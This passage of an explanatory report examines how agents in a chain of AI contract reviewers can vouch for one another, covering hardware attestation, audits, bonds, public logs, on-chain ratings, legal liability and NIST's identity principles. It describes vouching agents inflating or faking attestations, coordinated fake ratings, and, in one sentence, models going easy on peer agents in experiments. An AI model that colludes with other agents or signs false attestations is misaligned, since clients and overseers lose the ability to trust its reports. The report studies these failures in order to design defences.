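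Confidentiality can fail in the same way. Suppose the company does not allow any outsider to learn both the supplier's name and its prices. B sends C the price clauses with the names removed, and sends another agent the names without the prices. Both agents follow their instructions, but both store their work with the same cloud company, which can match the names to the prices. A could collect attestations from every agent involved without finding the problem.

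The rule covers what the agents do together, so no number of statements about single agents can show that it was followed. Somebody has to compare the final text with the original or trace where every part of the contract went, and an agent that sees only its own link in the chain can't do either.

### Hardware reports over several hops

These problems also arise with hardware attestation. B can forward a processor's signed report unchanged, but the report describes one machine to one verifier. Suppose T and B both run in protected virtual machines, on processors from different manufacturers. B sends T's machine a fresh random number and receives a valid report. A does the same with B's machine. A now knows which software B is running, but B's report contains nothing about T.

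A could infer something about T if it has read B's software and found that the software accepts results only from machines that pass a check. A would still need to know:

- which fingerprints B's software accepts for T, and whether A would accept them too
- when the check took place
- whether T's result came from the machine that passed the check
- whether that machine has changed since.

Forough and colleagues warn that someone can restore a protected machine to an older snapshot or replay old messages to it. The machine may then appear correctly attested while working with outdated information.

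Forough and colleagues conclude that no current platform natively supports a chain of hardware attestations. If A has verified B, and B has verified T, whether A may trust T depends on the exact claims in the reports, how the agents delegated the work, and whether anyone has authorised B to re-attest. A complete set of rules would have to cover the integrity of the software, the origin of each result, freshness, revocation and the scope of each delegation, and still be quick to check. Forough and colleagues say nobody has proposed one.

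Some systems provide parts of it. Omega, a platform that runs agents in protected virtual machines, adds a fingerprint of an agent's full software configuration to the messages the agent sends, so that other agents can check the configuration before they cooperate. BlockA2A combines hardware reports with a shared ledger of what each agent did. But Forough and colleagues find that Omega doesn't fully solve the problems of freshness and tracing results over long chains. Even if all of this worked, A would know which software ran at every link, but not whether T's test clauses were any good.

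### What A can do about it

The most effective remedy is probably for B to forward T's original attestation and the evidence behind it. A can then see T's conditions and the date of the test, ask T directly about withdrawals, and recognise the same test when another agent presents it. A also no longer depends on B's wording. If A knows T and has its own reasons to trust it, the chain has only one link, and the figure in the table rises from 72 per cent to 85. If A has never heard of T, it still needs B's judgement of T, so the chain still has two links.

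B may refuse, because A could buy from T directly next time. T may not want its test clauses to circulate either. A public record would solve the access problem but expose everyone's business relationships. Larsen and Moghaddam rate this risk four out of five in NostrAgent, where any observer can reconstruct the whole network of attestations.

Limiting the number of links is simpler. In NostrAgent, lowering the limit from four links to three made score calculations 6.8 times faster in a network of 50 agents. A lower limit also shortens the reach of a ring of fakes, but it doesn't restrict how many paths can count towards a score. With *d* = 0.5, a four-link path with perfect weights contributes 0.0625, but eleven such paths together score 0.51, which is higher than the score from a single perfect direct attestation. B can also make a chain look shorter than it is by re-attesting without naming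 T.

A could therefore refuse re-attestations and require every vouching agent to have examined C itself. If the agents comply, this prevents hidden loops and keeps one test from being counted more than once. But B could copy T's result and present it as its own, so A should ask for a transcript of B's test with signatures from C's side. The bigger drawback is that agents must duplicate each other's tests, and A will find fewer agents willing to vouch. It would take less testing to let B forward T's attestation unchanged and sign only what B knows, such as how often T's earlier results have proved right.

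Checks at every link also help, though perhaps less than Mittal's simulation suggests. In the simulation, a chain of five agents gives a correct result about 5 per cent of the time without Mittal's safeguards and more than 80 per cent of the time with them. The safeguards include a check at each link that catches half of all errors. But each agent in the chain with safeguards is also more reliable, at about 92 per cent instead of 55. Five such agents would be right about 66 per cent of the time without any checks, so most of the improvement comes from choosing better agents. All of these figures follow from numbers Mittal assumed, not from measurements of real agents.

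Finally, A can check some of C's summaries itself, however long the chain is. If C left out a liability in 2 of 40 clauses, and A reads 5 clauses chosen at random, A has a 24 per cent chance of finding an omission. With 8 such clauses, the chance rises to 69 per cent. A quick check of one contract is therefore likely to expose an agent that frequently omits liabilities, but it often misses a rare omission.

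After sixty contracts, A has checked 300 clauses from its own work, as many as T checked. Suppose it has found nine omissions. If B's claim of fewer than one in 100 were true, A would expect to find about three at most, and the chance of finding nine or more would be less than one in 200. Mittal recommends this kind of comparison, in which a client discounts a vouching agent whose predictions are regularly too favourable. The chain then ends in results that A has seen for itself, so A doesn't need a trust anchor to judge B's claims about quality. For claims about where C sent the text, A still depends on somebody who could see C's network traffic.

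## Who keeps the vouching agents honest?

A can read some of C's summaries, but it has to trust B about what it can't see. It could hire an inspector to check B, but then it would need a reason to trust the inspector. A second inspector to check the first would raise the same problem, and so would every inspector after that, so A has to choose where to stop.

| Where A stops | What A relies on | How it can fail |
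|---|---|---|
| An accredited authority | The authority is competent and independent. | The companies it certifies may be paying it. |
| A public log of attestations | Somebody will spot a false entry and object. | The people who could spot it may have no reason to object. |
| Money at stake | B loses more by lying than it gains. | Nobody may be able to prove that B lied. |
| A's own results | A has records of how B's earlier attestations turned out. | Records take a long time to build, and cover only what A can see. |

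### A market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average gets worse and the price falls further. Mittal argues that agents that advertise their own skills form the same kind of market.

In Mittal's model, bad agents succeed at a rate *l* and good agents at a higher rate *h*. Good agents make up a share λ of the total. Any agent can claim to be good at no cost, so clients learn nothing from the claim and expect the average:

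*ρ* = λ*h* + (1 − λ)*l*

Suppose *l* is 0.55, *h* is 0.92, and half the agents are good. Clients then expect a success rate of 0.735. If they pay 100 times the expected rate, every agent earns 73.50 per job. An agent that spends 10 per job on a better model earns the same 73.50, so it would do better to save the 10. Once all the good agents do this, the success rate falls to 0.55 and every agent earns 55.

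A credential can reverse the collapse if it costs bad agents more than good ones. Let *k* be what a good agent pays to earn it, *k* + *c* what a bad agent pays to fake it, and *g* the extra income from being known as good, here 92 − 55 = 37. Mittal proves that clients can tell the two types apart by the credential when

*k* ≤ *g* and *c* > *g* − *k*

The first condition makes the credential worth earning for a good agent, and the second makes it not worth faking for a bad one. Suppose a hard test costs a good agent 5, and a bad agent can pass only by spending 45 on outside help. The bad agent would earn 92 − 45 = 47 by cheating, which is less than the 55 it gets honestly. If the help cost only 30, it would earn 62 by cheating, so it would cheat.

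Mittal also simulated the market with the same success rates of 0.55 and 0.92, averaging the results over 24 random seeds. Half the agents started out good, and each agent then repeatedly chose whatever had paid best. When claims were free, the success rate that clients experienced fell to 0.55 within a few rounds, and almost no agent still invested in quality. When faking cost 1.5 times what it gained, the success rate stayed near 0.92 and 58 per cent of agents invested. The success rate jumped from about 0.65 to 0.92 as the cost of faking passed the gain.

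The simulation used no language models, and Mittal assumed that someone could always tell whether a result was right. The simulation therefore shows that the equations behave as expected but gives no estimate for a real market.

In this model, the market also depends on B's honesty. If C's credential is an attestation from B, and B will sign anything for 10, a bad agent can buy the same credential and the market collapses again. B's own market is similar, because A can't easily tell an attestation based on 300 careful trials from one B wrote without testing anything, so B may earn the same fee for either.

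### An authority, and who pays it

An authority could certify vouching agents by testing them. It might give B 300 summaries in which a lawyer has planted 60 omissions, and count how many of them B reports. If B reports 57, the authority can certify that B caught 95 per cent of the planted omissions on that date. The test measures how well B judges other agents' work, but it is weaker evidence of honesty, because B gains nothing by hiding an omission from the examiner. B's model might still go easy on an agent it has worked with, as models did in the experiments on protecting peers.

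A's software also has to recognise the authority. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* describes a proposal from Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials, for machine-readable "trust lists" that agents could consult when they first meet. Whoever keeps the list becomes A's trust anchor. Indicio has shown an AI agent verifying a person's credential, but authentication between two agents is still only planned.

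The authority's independence matters as much as its competence. Good experimental evidence on this comes from outside computing. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants had to commission pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

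For two years, the researchers changed the rules for a random selection of plants. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, presumably because a favourable report had become harder to get.

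An agent marketplace could copy most of this by charging every provider a fee, using the money to pay vouching agents, assigning them at random and repeating some of their tests. C's operator could then not shop around for a lenient B. But the researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Inspectors could also remeasure a chimney's emissions with an instrument, whereas two honest readers may disagree about whether a summary is accurate.

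The conflict of interest is worse in the contract review than it was in Gujarat, where auditors didn't sell the products of the plants they audited. B chose C, built its own analysis on C's summaries, and gets paid when A accepts the result.

### What a public log needs

Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, is the best-known case of a log that exposed false statements. A certificate authority submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed promise to publish it. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without these promises, so an authority can't leave one out unnoticed. Website owners can search the logs for certificates in their name that they never requested.

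In 2015 Google found certificates for its own domains that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued without Google's permission. More problems with Symantec's certificates emerged, and by late 2018 Chrome had stopped trusting them. Although the log imposed no penalty itself, it worked because Google could recognise a false entry at once, had a strong reason to object, and made the browser that could exclude Symantec.

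Attestations about behaviour have no obvious equivalent of the website owner. C's operator will notice and complain if B publishes an unfair criticism of C, but has an incentive to keep quiet about undeserved praise, even though it may know the praise is false. C's competitors have a reason to object, but they would first have to test C themselves, and A might suspect them of bias. A marketplace that logs attestations would therefore also need to pay somebody to repeat the tests, and A's software would have to refuse any attestation that isn't in the log.

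### Money at stake

Mittal suggests that a vouching agent post a bond, which goes to a harmed client if an audit shows that the agent inflated its results. Suppose B earns 100 from a false attestation, and audits catch 5 per cent of false attestations. If B forfeits *F* when caught, lying costs it 0.05 × *F* on average. This exceeds 100 only if

*F* > 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000

If B must also give back the 100, the threshold falls to 1,900. Better audits reduce it much more. If they catch 20 per cent of false attestations, a forfeit of just over 500 is enough.

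The bond has to grow with the number of attestations. If B posts 2,000 once and signs 50 false attestations before the first audit, it earns 5,000 and can lose only 2,000. But if B posts 2,000 for each attestation, an honest B with 40 outstanding has 80,000 tied up, which favours large companies.

B's future business can also serve as a kind of bond. Mittal estimates that an agent caught overclaiming loses future income worth roughly

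δ ÷ (1 − δ) × *p* × *g*

where *p* is the chance of detection in each period, *g* is the gain per period, and δ is how much the agent values income in the next period compared with income now. If δ is 0.95, *p* is 0.05 and *g* is 100, the loss comes to 95, slightly less than the gain from lying. Reputation alone would then just fail to deter B. It would deter B even less if B could return under a new name.

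These calculations assume that somebody can establish that an attestation was false. Suppose B attests that C leaves out a liability in fewer than 1 clause in 100, and the terms of the bond call for an audit of 100 clauses. The parties have to agree how many omissions prove a breach:

| B forfeits the bond at | Chance of forfeit if C's true rate is 1 per cent | Chance of forfeit if C's true rate is 3 per cent |
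|---|---|---|
| 3 or more omissions | 8 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 5 or more omissions | 0.3 per cent | 18 per cent |

Under the stricter rule, B is punished about one time in twelve even though its claim was almost exactly right. Under the looser rule, B usually keeps its money even when C is three times as bad as B said. If the parties choose the looser rule and audit one attestation in four, they have about a 5 per cent chance of catching such a false attestation, as in the example above.

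Somebody also has to decide what counts as an omission. A program on a blockchain can hold B's deposit and pay it out automatically, but it can't determine whether the summary of clause 15 is missing something important. If a language model decides, A has to trust that model. If A decides, A has a reason to find fault because it receives the deposit.

Bonds work best when the signed statements are enough to prove the breach. Ethereum, a large blockchain, takes part of the deposit of any participant that signs two conflicting votes, and the two signed votes are sufficient proof. B's bond could work the same way if B signed a statement to one client that C passed a test and another to a different client that C failed the same run. Even a very large bond may not deter a false claim that C sent the contract text to nobody else, since a leak might never be discovered.

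### Ratings on a public registry

A can avoid most of these difficulties by using its own results. A doesn't have to trust an auditor to know that B recommended an agent whose summaries turned out to be bad. But at four contracts a month, A needs fifteen months to collect results from the sixty contracts in the earlier example. Using other clients' experience would be quicker, provided those clients are real.

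ERC-8004 is a standard for sharing such information on blockchains, where agents can find each other without a central operator. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings of agents.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker could repeat the work with money at stake, verify a mathematical proof of the calculation, or rely on a hardware report.

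*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every ERC-8004 registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 until 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. The validation registry is the part of the standard closest to attestation, but the paper found none working on any of the three blockchains, so that part has produced no evidence yet.

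| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
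| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and grouped accounts with a common source. A common source suggests but doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. Two strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange could end up in one group, and a careful cheat could avoid detection by funding each account separately. The researchers also found groups that worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores with the same labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

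The registry makes cheating easy. An agent's owner can't rate it from the account that owns it, but can do so from another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever used the agent, and between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a task. A rating can also be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

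A limit on the size of ratings would help less than one might expect. Suppose C has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and its operator wants to raise the average to *t*. If the highest permitted rating is 100, the operator needs

*n* × (*t* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *t*)

fake ratings of 100, rounded up. If C has ten ratings with an average of 85, five fakes bring it to 90. On Base they would cost less than two cents. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the typical agent needs only one fake to reach 90.

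Even honest ratings are hard to combine, because reviewers use the same field for different things. Some enter a mark out of 5, some a mark out of 100, and others an agent's revenue in dollars, so an average of the entries has no clear meaning.

ERC-8004's designers warn against simply averaging everyone's ratings. They expect clients to choose which reviewers to count, and other companies to build better scores from the raw data. Xiong and colleagues reply that no reliable system for judging the reviewers exists yet. There has also been little money to steal so far. On Base, the median agent whose income they could trace had received 70 cents.

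They recommend accepting only ratings tied to a real payment or task, fixing a scale for each kind of rating, and limiting the influence of accounts funded from the same source. These changes would raise the cost of cheating, as Mittal's model requires. But C's operator could still pay C a few cents for a trivial job and then give C a good rating, so ratings should also be weighted by how much the reviewer spent.

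### Who pays when an attestation is false

Suppose B attests that C's summary of clause 15 is accurate. The summary is wrong, and A's company signs a contract with a penalty that later costs it 50,000. None of the agents can pay. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that software may carry out a transaction, but the legal principal remains a person or an institution. The claim would therefore be against the company that operates B.

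That company could try to blame the software. After its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds, Air Canada argued in 2024 that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but it would be surprising if they let companies escape liability this easily.

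*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) states that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents, and that the EU's AI Act classifies risks but doesn't settle who is responsible when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. A's company may still have a remedy, because the ordinary law of contracts and negligence applies.

A's company can most simply claim under its contract with B's operator, but the amount it can recover depends on the terms. If B's operator charged 40 for the job and limited its liability to that fee, A's company might recover 40 of the 50,000 it lost.

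The position is harder if A relied on T, the testing company's agent, because A's company has no contract with T's operator. In a similar English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favourable reference for a customer that later collapsed, and an advertising agency that had relied on the reference lost money. The House of Lords held that someone who gives such a reference can owe a duty of care to the person relying on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". T's operator could attach a similar disclaimer to every attestation, although later legislation allows courts to strike down unreasonable disclaimers.

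Liability for a statement also depends on its purpose. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an investor bought a company's shares relying on its audited accounts and then sued the auditors. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty because they had not prepared the audit to guide share purchases. By the same reasoning, an attestation's audience and permitted-use fields could affect who may claim. If B addressed its attestation to A for contract 4471, another company that found a copy would probably have a weak case.

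A's company would also have to show that B's operator was careless, and a wrong answer from a language model doesn't prove that. The company could point to missing tests, or to a marking model that the operator knew was unreliable. The operator would reply that A had the contract and could have read clause 15, which might reduce the damages.

A claim for deliberate deceit is usually stronger, but it requires proof that someone knew the statement was false. Suppose B's written reasoning mentions the missing penalty and B signs anyway, while no employee of its operator knows. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal decided *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over trades between computer programs, by asking what the programmer had known. That worked because the program followed fixed rules. Nobody programmed B to hide this penalty, so a court taking the same approach might find that nobody knew the statement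 was false.

Product liability law probably wouldn't help either. The EU's revised directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates individuals for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a company's loss on a bad contract.

Lawyers who work on payments see similar gaps. At a conference panel described in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Judie Rinearson of the law firm K&L Gates said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. The panel also discussed the law of delegation, which developed around human representatives such as estate agents. In a dispute, the parties compare evidence about the transaction with the relevant laws and policies, so a signed attestation would at least give A's company good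 evidence of what B claimed.

### NIST's work on agent identity

Before A's company can claim against anyone, it has to know whose agent signed. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, began work on this in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NCCoE asked how companies might identify agents and what information an agent's identity should include. NIST (2026) also invited comments on auditing, on preventing agents from denying their actions, and on prompt injection. The comment period ended on 2 April.

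Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said that the centre received about 650 emails, most with dozens of pages attached. According to Biometric Update, he also said that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such a project. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to start afresh.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described problems raised in the comments. People often share their own passwords with agents, so a log can't show whether the person or the agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

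*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October with ten design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes are high. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from the agent's decisions about what to try, and record its actions in a log it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

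The work is at an early stage. Biometric Update reports that the centre plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems, but the project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is less definite. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.) In mid-November the page still invited comments on whether a demonstration would be the best approach, and the centre had not yet published a draft project description. The centre has published a summary of the consultation and now takes comments continuously.

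These principles would help A's company establish which firm operated B and what B was allowed to do. They don't provide a way to certify B's judgement of other agents, so A's company would still have to prove that B's statement about clause 15 was false and that B's operator should have known.
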